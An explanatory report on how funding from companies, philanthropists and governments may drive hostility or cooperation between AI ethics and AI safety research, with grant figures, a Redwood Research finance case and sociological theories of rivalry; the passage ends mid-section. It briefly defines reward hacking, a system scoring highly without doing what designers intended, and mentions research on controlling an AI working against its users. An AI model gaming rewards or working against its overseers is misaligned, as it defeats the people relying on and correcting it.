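# How funding shapes conflict and cooperation between AI ethics and AI safety research

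## The two communities, the three kinds of funder and the question

AI ethics and AI safety are fields of research on the harm artificial intelligence can do. AI ethics covers the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI systems. AI safety covers how to keep AI systems reliable and under human control, and includes work on catastrophic outcomes such as human extinction. The fields overlap considerably, but most researchers in one pay little attention to the other, and some try to discredit it. Both fields depend on money from companies, philanthropists and governments. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) asked how far this funding encourages the hostility, and left the question open. They call the two fields together "responsible AI".

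### Where the two fields come from

AI ethics grew out of studies of systems already in use. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, trace the field to findings of discrimination in face analysis, health care and web search. In one of these studies, published in 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru compared the error rates of face-analysis software across combinations of traits, such as skin type together with gender, so that a good average could not hide a bad result for one group. The field has since taken up other problems, including automated decisions that people cannot appeal, data collection without consent and the treatment of the crowdworkers who label data. Its researchers audit deployed systems, work with the people those systems affect, and draw on law, the social sciences and computer science. Its two main conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and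 Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both began in 2018.

AI safety started from machines that did not exist yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could slip out of human control, and that researchers should work on the problem before anyone builds one. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning this worry into a technical agenda. In it Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, and five co-authors listed five problems:

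- negative side effects, or damage that a system does on the way to its goal;
- reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted;
- scalable oversight, or how people can supervise work that is too large or too difficult for them to check in full;
- safe exploration, or how a system can try new actions without causing an accident;
- robustness to distributional shift, or whether a system still works when conditions differ from those of its training.

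AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Its researchers publish at general machine-learning conferences, and much of their newest work appears first as preprints and blog posts. The field is also closely tied to one group of donors. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) explains that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible for humanity in the long term, generally fund safety research.

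Researchers in the two fields accept different kinds of evidence. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by title and abstract. By this classification, 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, and only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva and Oduro are severe critics of AI safety and defined it around highly capable systems, which probably widens the gap somewhat, but the direction of the result fits how researchers in both fields describe their own work.

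The two fields also overlap. Ethics researchers who work on transparency and safety researchers who work on interpretability are both trying to understand models whose workings nobody can read directly. Roytburg and Miller single out two arguments behind the hostility between the fields. Critics of safety say that speculation about future disasters draws talent, funding and attention away from people whom AI already harms, so money is already part of the dispute. Critics of ethics say that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to act on. Vox's 2022 article *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* adds a harsher version of the second criticism: many safety researchers regarded the ethics work at large AI labs as public relations.

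### Is "ethics versus safety" a false binary?

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, object to this division into two camps. They wrote after a public quarrel over a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development, and they describe the camps mainly to criticize that description. In the caricature, an ethics researcher cares about social harm, thinks the causes are social and dismisses recent progress as hype, while a safety researcher cares about extinction, thinks the causes are technical and belongs to effective altruism.

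People mix these views. Someone can believe that AI will soon do most paid work and that the worst danger is the power of the companies that own it. Researchers disagree separately about open-source models, about whether talk of extinction helps those companies, and about how much anyone can steer the technology. The political left and right both include people who take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously and people who dismiss it. Bristow and colleagues also note that both supposed camps think technology companies neglect their responsibilities, and that they support many of the same policies. They worry that the binary will come true if enough people repeat it, because people who sort themselves into two groups find it easier to stereotype each other.

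Others have found divisions inside the camps. Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, describe a spectrum of views within AI ethics, from people who expect better technology to fix society's defects to people who stress the unacceptable risks of AI.

A rough division can still be measured. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on ethics or safety from twelve conferences and classified each by its vocabulary. Only 9.5% of the papers used terms from both the ethics and the safety keyword lists, and 83.1% of the co-authorship links between researchers stayed within one field, which is much more separation than chance would produce. But the same data also give Bristow and colleagues a good deal of support, because 51% of authors with at least two papers in the collection had used both vocabularies across their work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh keep the two-way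 split but acknowledge that it is a convenience. The labels seem reasonable for papers, venues and patterns of collaboration. They are much less reliable for individual people, which is a problem for any study that assigns researchers to a camp because of who pays them.

### Four ways of treating the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sort work in each field by how it treats the other, scoring each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement is how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions or with the tension between the fields. A score of 1 means that the other field never comes up, 2 that it is mentioned in passing, 3 that its positions are a major thread, and 4 that they are the central topic. Integration is how far a paper brings the two fields' concerns into one framework. A score of 1 means that the paper stays entirely inside one field's framing or treats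 the other field only as an opponent, 2 that it uses topics or techniques from both without really connecting them, 3 that it explicitly argues that the concerns are connected, and 4 that it offers a joint definition, method or proposal that serves both fields. Scores below 3 count as low, and the combinations of high and low scores on the two axes give four engagement modes.

The table applies them to the single question of whose values a model should follow. The examples are invented. One involves a reward model, a program that learns from people's ratings to score another model's answers.

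| Engagement mode | Engagement | Integration | How researchers might treat the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Ethics researchers argue that no procedure can merge conflicting values into one target, and that safety researchers who look for one are passing off their own values as everybody's. |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Engineers build a reward model that predicts ratings more accurately. They never ask who the raters are or what ethics researchers have written about them. |
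| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | A team trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and to respect several cultures' values, presents both as parts of one goal, and leaves the dispute between the fields alone. |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Researchers from both fields have several communities write the principles for training a model, then report which conflicts between the communities the method could not settle. |

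Values are a good test case because the fields overlap most on them. In the corpus that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied, between a quarter and three eighths of the papers in the two high-engagement modes dealt with moral reasoning, and a similar share dealt with reward models. About a tenth of the disengaged papers dealt with each topic.

Two of the modes are scored differently from how they are defined in words. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the other field, but their scoring counts every paper that scores low on both axes, including a purely technical study of noisy data whose author had no reason to mention ethics. This helps explain why 95.4% of papers were classed as disengaged. Compartmentalized coexistence is defined as groups that share a conference or a label but talk past each other, without real integration, yet the scoring rule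 requires high integration. A count of papers in this mode is therefore weak evidence of what happens between people at a shared conference.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging for shared research problems, but they do not claim that it is always best, so the table is not a ranking. Confrontation can expose whose evidence a field treats as authoritative. It can also expose how money affects public debate, which people on a joint project might avoid discussing to stay polite. If funding does distort one side's research, someone needs to point that out. Disengagement lets researchers get on with their work and can shield an institution's funding from political fights.

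Bridging can force two independent lines of inquiry together, or weaken a demand that was right in its original form. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. They warn that unity imposed from the top could leave one group deciding whose methods count. They also worry about "human-washing", in which safety researchers add human participants to a study for appearances. A few critics reject bridging altogether because they see nothing of value on the other side. So a funder could produce more bridging papers without improving anything.

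### Three kinds of funder, five properties of funding

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish three kinds of funding. Industry funding comes from companies, mainly those that build or sell AI, and includes the salaries of their own researchers. Philanthropic funding comes from foundations and wealthy donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a prominent example in AI safety. State funding comes from governments, through research councils, ministries, public institutes or the military.

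One researcher can draw on several kinds of funder at once, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's paper would be hard to assign to a single kind. UK Research and Innovation, the British government's research funder, supported Gyevnár's work. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt co-founded, supported Kasirzadeh's, and Kasirzadeh is also affiliated with Google DeepMind.

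The kind of funder, or source, is only one property of funding, and four others could matter independently of it.

The size of grants matters because research methods differ widely in cost. One researcher told Bo and colleagues that a computational paper costs less than a thousand dollars. Another lost a major grant and had to abandon a study of how people interact with AI, which was estimated to cost $300,000. A field with small grants may drift towards cheaper methods even if all its funders would like more work with people.

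Concentration is the share of a field's money that comes from its largest funders. If a field has ten foundations with different priorities, a researcher who annoys one can apply to the others. Annoying a foundation that pays for most of the field is risky, even if its staff are generous and hands-off.

Conditions are what a recipient must do or avoid in return for the money, such as working on a set topic, meeting a deadline or showing the funder a draft before publication. A company grant with no conditions could leave researchers more freedom than a government contract with many.

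In-kind funding is support other than money, such as computing power, data or access to models. It deserves separate attention because a grant record may not show it and other funders often cannot replace it. For example, only a company that runs a widely used AI system has the full record of how people use that system.

### The open question

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask, "To what extent do specific funding sources incentivize 'radical confrontation' over 'critical bridging'?" They write that private funding is among several social and economic factors that may be the main drivers of radical confrontation, though their own study of papers could not test this. They also ask how to design funding-neutral spaces, meaning programmes or venues in which no funder can set the agenda, choose the participants or block results. Such spaces would have to reward joint work over brand differentiation,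 in which a group stresses its differences from similar groups to attract funders, staff or attention.

Suppose safety groups funded by a certain foundation hardly ever write papers with ethics researchers. There are at least three possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

The foundation may have chosen groups that were never interested in ethics. This is a selection effect, in which a funder backs people who already hold the views or use the methods it favours. The field can change a great deal even if no individual changes their mind, because only the groups that the foundation funds can hire. The remedy would be to fund a wider range of groups.

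Or the groups may have given up joint work after receiving the grant, perhaps because papers with ethics researchers did not improve their chances of renewal. That is an influence effect, in which money changes what its recipients study, say or leave unsaid. Funding a wider range of groups would help less here, because the new grantees would face the same pressure unless the terms of the grants changed.

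The third possibility is that the foundation's money has no effect on joint work, and that something else explains both the funding and the behaviour. Discipline is an obvious candidate. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than sociotechnical and governance researchers did. Most respondents came through a conference meant for both fields, so the survey probably understates how isolated technical researchers are in general. If the foundation mostly funds people with technical training, its grantees will look isolated even if nobody at the foundation has a view on ethics. Politics could also explain both. A researcher who distrusts large technology companies may refuse their money and attack the safety teams they employ, so funding and confrontation would be correlated without either causing the other.

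These explanations can all be true at once. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) argues that financial interests and competition contribute to the divide but are not its only causes, which seems a sensible starting assumption. Dates can help separate the explanations. If a group's behaviour was the same for years before its first grant, selection looks more likely than influence. But this test can mislead, because a group that expects a foundation to dislike joint work may drop the work before it applies. The money has then changed the group's behaviour before any grant, and the record will look just like selection.

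## Who pays, according to grant records and accounts

AI safety has one dominant private funder, which publishes much of what it gives. Money for AI ethics comes from foundations, research councils, universities and companies that record it under many headings. It is much harder to total, so any comparison of the two fields is rough. The records can still show the scale of the main sources and how far safety groups depend on a few donors.

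### Money for safety

Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder, investigates possible grants and recommends them to wealthy donors, who then pay. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting, training and supporting people who work in the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. It approved its largest safety grant so far, $160 million, for Resolution, a new organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Grantees may spend these commitments over several years.

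Most of Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that it gave over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors. He did not give the split for AI.

Other private donors are much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $34.9 million in 2025. In September 2026, Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures offered up to $10 million for work on what countries other than the US and China can do about advanced AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 453*.

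Governments became funders later. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme of the research agency ARIA. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its own institute, and Australia set aside A$29.9 million over four. These amounts come from a dataset of 79 grants and programmes that a contributor posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026. The dataset's method needs closer examination, which follows below.

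AI companies probably spend a great deal on safety research, but the money goes to salaries and computing power, and they do not have to publish a total. Even a public promise can be hard to convert into dollars. In 2023, OpenAI promised its "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, but it disbanded the team in May 2024. Grant databases do not record the promise or the computing power the team actually used.

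### Money for ethics

The largest recent commitment on the ethics side is Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme to make AI serve the public. Ten American foundations, including the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, announced it in October 2025. The programme averages $100 million a year, but much of the money will pay for things other than research.

Research councils run smaller programmes. UK Research and Innovation put £31 million into Responsible AI UK, a network of university researchers, in 2023. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and Amazon agreed in 2019 to put up to $10 million each into a joint programme of research on fairness in AI.

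Universities also fund ethics research through salaries. A law professor who studies automated welfare decisions may never apply for a grant, and her salary appears in the law faculty's accounts, whereas a safety nonprofit has to raise money for all its salaries. Comparing grants therefore understates funding for ethics research, though counting these university salaries probably wouldn't close the gap with a funder that commits $1 billion in a year. Company ethics teams, such as the fairness and accountability group at Microsoft Research, are as hard to count as company safety teams.

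### New money from AI fortunes

Two AI companies could soon change these amounts. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, had a 26% stake in the company worth about $130 billion in March 2026. That month its chair, Bret Taylor, promised to invest at least $1 billion during the year in areas including health, jobs and community programmes, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). An earlier pledge of $25 billion for health and "AI resilience" has no time frame, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

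AI resilience includes model safety, the safety of young users and preparation for biological threats. Researchers in both fields could plausibly apply, but it is unclear how much either field will get. The foundation's past giving is a poor guide because it paid out only $7.6 million in 2024, including $1 million to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for superalignment research.

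Anthropic's money may lean more towards safety. The company has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Many founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, AFP reported in *From Carnegie to Claude* (The New Indian Express, 2026). More than 60 current and former employees have signed a pledge to give away 10% of their wealth. But Giving What We Can, the organisation behind that pledge, divides its causes among global health, animal welfare and risks to humanity, so AI safety will have to compete with other causes for that money.

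Estimates of this wealth are large and vary widely. *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*, published by Spear's, uses a Forbes estimate of $15.5 billion for each Anthropic co-founder to value the 80% pledge at $86.8 billion. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article critical of safety funding, had valued the same pledge at $37.8 billion, based on a lower company valuation. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Berger forecasts that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but Stan (2026) explains in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this projection assumes both companies list. Anthropic has since done so. One philanthropy adviser told Spear's that he had yet to see hard evidence of billions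 committed.

Both companies also make it harder to separate industry funding from philanthropic funding. A foundation whose money comes from OpenAI shares is legally a charity, but it becomes richer when those shares rise in value.

The table lists the main amounts. Their total would be misleading because some are pledges, some cover several years and some fund much more than research.

| Field | Funder | Year | Amount | Who counted | What was counted |
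|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving | Commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Safety | Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving | The same |
| Safety | Coefficient Giving | 2026 | Over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving | The same, as a forecast for the full year |
| Safety | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $34.9 million | LessWrong dataset | The fund's announced total |
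| Safety | Eight government bodies and programmes | Mostly 2023–2025 | About $339 million | Sum of entries in the LessWrong dataset | Announced budgets and grants, some lasting up to five years |
| Ethics | Ten foundations (Humanity AI) | 2025 | $500 million | The foundations | A five-year pledge, not only for research |
| Ethics | UK Research and Innovation | 2023 | £31 million | The funder | Responsible AI UK |
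| Ethics | National Science Foundation and Amazon | 2019 | Up to $20 million | The funders | A joint programme on fairness in AI |
| Unclear | OpenAI Foundation | 2024 | $7.6 million | Observer, from tax data | Grants paid for all purposes |
| Unclear | OpenAI Foundation | 2026 | At least $1 billion | Observer, from the foundation's chair | A pledge for health, AI resilience, jobs and other areas |

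### Does safety depend on very few donors?

Private funding for AI safety clearly comes mostly from a few donors. Coefficient (then called Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together account for 77% of the roughly $415 million in philanthropic grants in the LessWrong dataset. Their shares have since become very uneven, and in 2025 Coefficient committed ten times as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, describes how the field started with a small group of rich private donors, including the investor Peter Thiel, who was the lead donor to one of its first institutes.

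Coefficient's recent share of safety funding is probably higher than 40%. If company spending is included, its share is unknown. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives a lower estimate of 30 to 40% of all tracked safety funding, based on $336 million since 2017. That dollar figure seems unreliable, because the article also gives it as Coefficient's total for every cause since 2011, but Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025 alone. Coefficient also reports that it committed $519 million to safety in 2024 and 2025.

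Some safety groups operate without Coefficient's money, or with Coefficient as one of several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal supporters of the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, deliberately moved away from Coefficient's money, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts. A group without METR's reputation might find it much harder to do without Coefficient.

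Counting donors can also overstate how many people decide on grants. Coefficient is bringing in more outside donors, but its own staff still investigate the grants. To move faster, it now generally requires active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. This probably helps good applicants who need a quick answer, but it also means that the views of a few dozen people at most matter a great deal. If none of them sees value in joint work with ethics researchers, more donors to Coefficient will not get that work funded.

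A crash in AI share prices could also hit several of the field's main funders at once. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI companies, as the OpenAI Foundation and AI company employees obviously are. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest. The stake can no longer make them richer, but the amount available for grants still depends on Anthropic's value.

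The other half of the claim, that ethics funding is dispersed, remains untested. The funding comes from ten foundations, a research council and universities that pay thousands of salaries, but testing the claim requires knowing how much each funder gives to ethics research. A few large foundations may pay for most of the independent institutes. Humanity AI could concentrate decisions further, because its members now plan part of their giving together.

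### Did governments overtake philanthropy around 2023?

A LessWrong analysis of grant data concludes that governments overtook philanthropy as the larger funder in 2023, when several national institutes appeared within a short time. Its dataset covers 2005 to mid-2026 and contains $764 million in itemised grants, each listed with its amount, recipient and year. Over the whole period, philanthropy still leads, with about $415 million against $339 million for governments.

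The claim is defensible for 2023. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million for AI safety that year and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $42 million. Britain's £100 million, about $125 million, was more than the two combined. But the British figure was a budget announcement rather than a record of grants, and Britain did not spend all of it in 2023. Its lead shrinks or disappears if the money is spread over the following years.

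The evidence for the claim is weaker in the later years. The contributor had no total for Open Philanthropy after 2024, and the roughly $28 million entered for 2024 covered only technical safety. Coefficient's own figure for that year, which includes security and fieldbuilding, is $168 million. The difference matters because the dataset counts fieldbuilding when governments pay for it, as with the British taskforce.

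A rough annual comparison is fairer. The $339 million of government money, spread evenly over 2023 to 2025, comes to $113 million a year. The dataset appears to leave out the British institute's running costs of about £50 million a year. Adding them would raise the total to around $175 million a year, perhaps with some double counting. On that generous estimate, governments were about level with Coefficient alone in 2024, but in 2025 Coefficient committed twice as much. Over $1 billion is expected from Coefficient in 2026, so governments are now well behind unless they have started programmes on a similar scale.

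The contributor warns in the post that government budgets and private grants are different kinds of money, and the headline claim does not hold once that difference is considered. Governments did become a major source of safety funding around 2023, though, and a group that wants to avoid Coefficient has more places to apply than it had in 2020.

### What grant records miss

The biggest gap in the grant records is probably company pay. By the LessWrong count, interpretability research had received only $1.04 million in itemised grants, yet 657 preprints on the subject appeared in 2025 alone. It is more likely that money paid for these papers without leaving a grant record than that scientific attention has run far ahead of money, as the contributor suggests. Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ interpretability researchers, universities employ others, and some nonprofits pay for the work out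 of general grants that do not name a topic. Redwood Research, a small safety nonprofit, has to publish the pay of its most senior staff in its tax filings, but there is no such record for a researcher who does the same work inside a company.

In-kind funding is missing for a similar reason. Coefficient encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, and that money appears in its totals because grantees buy the computing power with their grants. The totals would not include the same computing power if an AI company donated it. They also leave out METR's access to unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which those companies provide voluntarily and could withdraw.

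Some money appears in more than one grant record. Donors often give to a fund, which then makes its own grants, so adding the OpenAI Foundation's $1 million for the fund at the Meridian Institute to that fund's grants would count the same money twice. Coefficient's arrangement with its donors can also lead to double counting. Good Ventures lists grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, so adding the two databases together would double a large part of the field's budget. The National Science Foundation's $20 million programme on safe learning systems included $5 million from Open Philanthropy, which should be counted under either government or philanthropy, but not both.

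The hardest part of comparing ethics and safety funding is deciding which field a grant belongs to. In March 2022 Open Philanthropy listed a grant of $13,277,348 to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on AI trends and impacts. It filed the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so anyone who follows the funder's headings will count it as safety. But the effects of AI on society are a central subject of AI ethics, so someone who sorts grants by subject could reasonably count it as ethics. Moving this grant from safety to ethics lowers one total by $13.3 million and raises the other by the same amount, which changes the difference between them by $26.6 million.

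Searches for AI grants can also miss those filed under another category. Open Philanthropy recommended $16.75 million for Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, for uses including research, workshops on AI alignment and fellowships. It filed the grant under building a community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, rather than under AI.

These choices explain how the same funder can have three different totals for the same year. For 2024, the grants database lists about $28 million for technical safety, Open Philanthropy gave a figure of about $50 million, and Coefficient later published a broader figure of $168 million. The choice of total can change the ratio of safety to ethics funding by a factor of six.

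### Redwood Research's missing revenue

Redwood Research's work includes studying how to keep an AI system under control even if it is working against its users. Its revenue was $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* opens with this drop as a sign of how fragile independent safety research is, though it acknowledges that a grant may simply have run out. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, which summarises the group's tax filings, confirms both figures and includes others that make the drop look less dramatic.

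| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.90 million | $2.34 million | $11.56 million |
| 2022 | $12.05 million | $12.76 million | $10.85 million |
| 2023 | $10.04 million | $12.59 million | $8.30 million |
| 2024 | $0.02 million | $2.92 million | $6.50 million |

Redwood was not close to running out of money. At its 2024 rate of spending, the $6.5 million it had left would have lasted more than two years. (Its net assets actually fell by only $1.8 million that year, although it spent $2.9 million more than it took in. The accounts must include an adjustment of about $1.1 million, which the summary leaves unexplained.)

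Large grants that arrive ahead of the spending explain much of this pattern. Under American accounting rules, a nonprofit generally records an unconditional multi-year grant as revenue in the year it is promised. Redwood started with four grants from Open Philanthropy worth $9.42 million, and by the end of 2021 it had spent less than a fifth of that year's revenue. Open Philanthropy recommended another $10.7 million in August 2022 to cover 18 months, until about February 2024, and gave a further $5.3 million in 2023. Redwood could therefore pay for its 2024 spending with money it had already recorded as revenue.

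Redwood had also become much smaller. Constellation began as a Redwood project and was then mainly an office that people from about 20 organisations shared. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation* lists $3 million for it in June 2023. By the time of a later grant, Open Philanthropy described Constellation as an independent research centre. Several Redwood researchers also left during 2023. The split and the departures probably account for much of the 77% fall in Redwood's spending, and with lower costs it needed less new money.

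The funder also continued to support Redwood. Good Ventures lists a later grant of $1.1 million to Redwood from Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety projects. The collapse in revenue is therefore poor evidence that anyone withdrew support, let alone punished Redwood for its research.

Redwood depended heavily on one funder, Open Philanthropy, whose grants up to 2023 total $28.4 million, including $3 million for Constellation. Redwood reported $35.3 million in contributions from 2021 to 2024. If Redwood recorded all of those grants in that period, Open Philanthropy provided about 80% of its contributions.

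This dependence has probably increased since. Coefficient recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, which is about twelve times Redwood's 2024 spending for each year of the grant. Stan gives the grant as $36 million, which may be one year's share. If Redwood records the full amount in 2026, its 2027 revenue could fall to almost nothing again while Coefficient is still funding nearly all its work.

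## Theories of how money could push research groups apart or together

Grant records show who paid for a group's research, but not whether the money changed how the group treats its rivals. Sociologists and economists have described several ways it could, mostly based on studies of protest movements, charities and medicine. None of them was writing about AI researchers, so any prediction about AI ethics and safety groups extends their theories to a new case.

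### Competition for donors

Organisations that want the same social change have good reason to help each other, but they also need the same donors, members and staff. In *Social Movement Industries*, Zald and McCarthy (1979) compare these organisations to firms that sell similar products, and ask when they will fight or cooperate.

One theory predicts more conflict between groups when money becomes scarce. The NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, shared its initials with a legal fund that had separated from it in 1957, and donors often sent money to the wrong one. For two decades this caused only some tension. The dispute became bitter in the late 1970s, when donations to civil rights groups were falling, and the NAACP tried to stop the fund from using its initials. By contrast, the American Civil Liberties Union took up other groups' issues in the early 1970s, campaigning against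 the Vietnam War and for abortion rights, but met little open hostility because donations were growing.

More funding does not always reduce conflict between groups. When more institutional money reached the tenants' movement in New York City, the groups became more varied and competed harder. Zald and McCarthy explain that when there are only a few large funders, each grant to one group looks like a loss to another. Groups that cannot get the money then attack the legitimacy of those that can, especially when everyone knows who received what.

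Funders also encourage conflict when they pick one proposal out of many, and cooperation when they fund coalitions. A dominant funder can even insist on unity, as the Ford Foundation did when it funded the Southwest Council of La Raza, which was meant to bring together existing Mexican-American organisations in several states.

Money for work on AI is growing, which should reduce conflict, but much of the recorded growth comes from Coefficient Giving's grants to safety groups. If Zald and McCarthy are right, ethics groups with no prospect of that money will question the legitimacy of the safety groups that receive it. This can be tested by checking whether the ethics groups' attacks become more frequent after large grants become public, and whether groups with secure university salaries join in less.

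A group can also respond to a rival by becoming more distinctive. The sociologist Emily Barman argued in 2002 that nonprofits stress their difference from rivals when they compete for donors. This is the brand differentiation that worries Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. *Competition and Resource Partitioning in Three Social Movement Industries* reports a related pattern among peace, women's and environmental organisations, whose goals and tactics became more specialised under competition.

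Groups that compete for donors may specialise, which is often harmless. A safety group might work only on interpretability, and an ethics group only on automated welfare decisions. They would have less to discuss but no reason to attack each other. Conflict starts when a group sets itself apart by criticising the other, for example by telling donors that it studies real harm while its rival studies science fiction. Competition for donors therefore probably explains disengagement better than it explains radical confrontation.

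Specialisation can make cooperation easier. In the Freedom Rides, activists from the Congress of Racial Equality challenged segregation on buses in the American South, and the NAACP supplied lawyers when police arrested them. Zald and McCarthy infer that groups agree more readily on who does what if their skills differ and their aims don't conflict. Ethics and safety researchers clearly have different skills, but they disagree about whether their aims conflict.

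### Boundary work

A harsher way to stand out is to claim that a rival's work is not proper research. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists draw a line between science and whatever they want to keep outside it, a practice he called boundary work. Scientists emphasise different features of science depending on the rival.

John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist, campaigned for more jobs and public money for scientists. When he argued against the clergy, he described science as practical and based on observable facts. Engineers were another obstacle, because many people thought they had built steam engines and telegraphs without much help from scientists. In arguing against them, he described science as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake. Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith, because science is both practical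 and theoretical, and Tyndall used whichever true description helped his case.

Gieryn expects boundary work when a profession wants to expand into another's territory, keep authority and resources for itself, or protect its independence. He adds that specialties within science probably use the same rhetoric against each other. AI ethics and AI safety are in this position.

His theory suggests that researchers will describe their own field differently to different audiences. A safety group might emphasise measurement and engineering when competing with ethics researchers for a grant, but the future of humanity when competing with an ordinary machine-learning lab. An ethics group might stress evidence from deployed systems when competing with safety researchers, and technical skill when competing with philosophers. Someone with access to several applications from one group could check this.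 If the group describes itself differently depending on its competitors, money or status is probably affecting its rhetoric. Otherwise, training or conviction is a better explanation.

In Gieryn's second case, anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh fought to exclude phrenologists, who claimed to read a person's character from the shape of the skull. The phrenologist George Combe failed to get a university chair or form a section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Yet some phrenological ideas about the brain later entered physiological psychology without him. This suggests that a field can absorb a rival's ideas and still exclude its people. Safety researchers might adopt topics such as bias and cultural values without citing or hiring the ethics researchers who developed them. Under Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's scoring, the resulting papers could count as compartmentalized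 coexistence.

Boundary work alone cannot show that funding caused a dispute, because scientists also want authority and jobs, and some criticisms of a rival's methods are correct.

### Channelling

A funder can change a movement by choosing which of its organisations survive. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides, summarises a 1986 study in which the sociologists J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert compared newspaper reports of civil rights protests with records of outside funding. The funding came after the protests and went mostly to moderate organisations, especially after the mid-1960s. It declined after 1973, once disruption had subsided. Jenkins and Eckert concluded that the money had "channeled" the movement's organisations in a moderate direction.

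They did not find that donors had simply bought off the movement. Some donors knowingly funded militant organisations, apparently intending to support them, and the money did not seem to distract activists from the Black Power agenda.

A foundation might prefer an AI ethics group that audits hiring software to one that campaigns to ban it, and an AI safety group that tests models to one that demands a halt to their development. Channelling would then make confrontation less common among funded groups. It might also help joint work, because a professional research project that brings two communities together is a respectable thing to fund. But criticism of the foundation, or of the companies that made its fortune, would come mostly from people without grants.

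Confrontation can also attract funding for groups that take no part in it. *Organizational Issues* describes a 1984 study by the sociologist Herbert Haines, who found that funding for moderate Black organisations increased between 1950 and 1970. He concluded that radicals' militancy had made donors more willing to fund the moderates. If the same happens in AI, a fierce public attack on safety research could lead a foundation to fund a moderate ethics institute. A researcher who later found that ethics funding and hostility had grown together might wrongly conclude that the funding had caused the hostility.

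### When can rival charities agree to compete less?

Economists have studied the narrower problem of charities wasting time competing for the same donations. *Brothers in alms?* (Aldashev, Marini and Verdier, 2014) opens with an example from Australia. In December 1984 the charity World Vision broke an understanding with the Australian Council of Churches by running a television appeal that competed with the Council's Christmas collection. World Vision later became the largest voluntary agency in the country.

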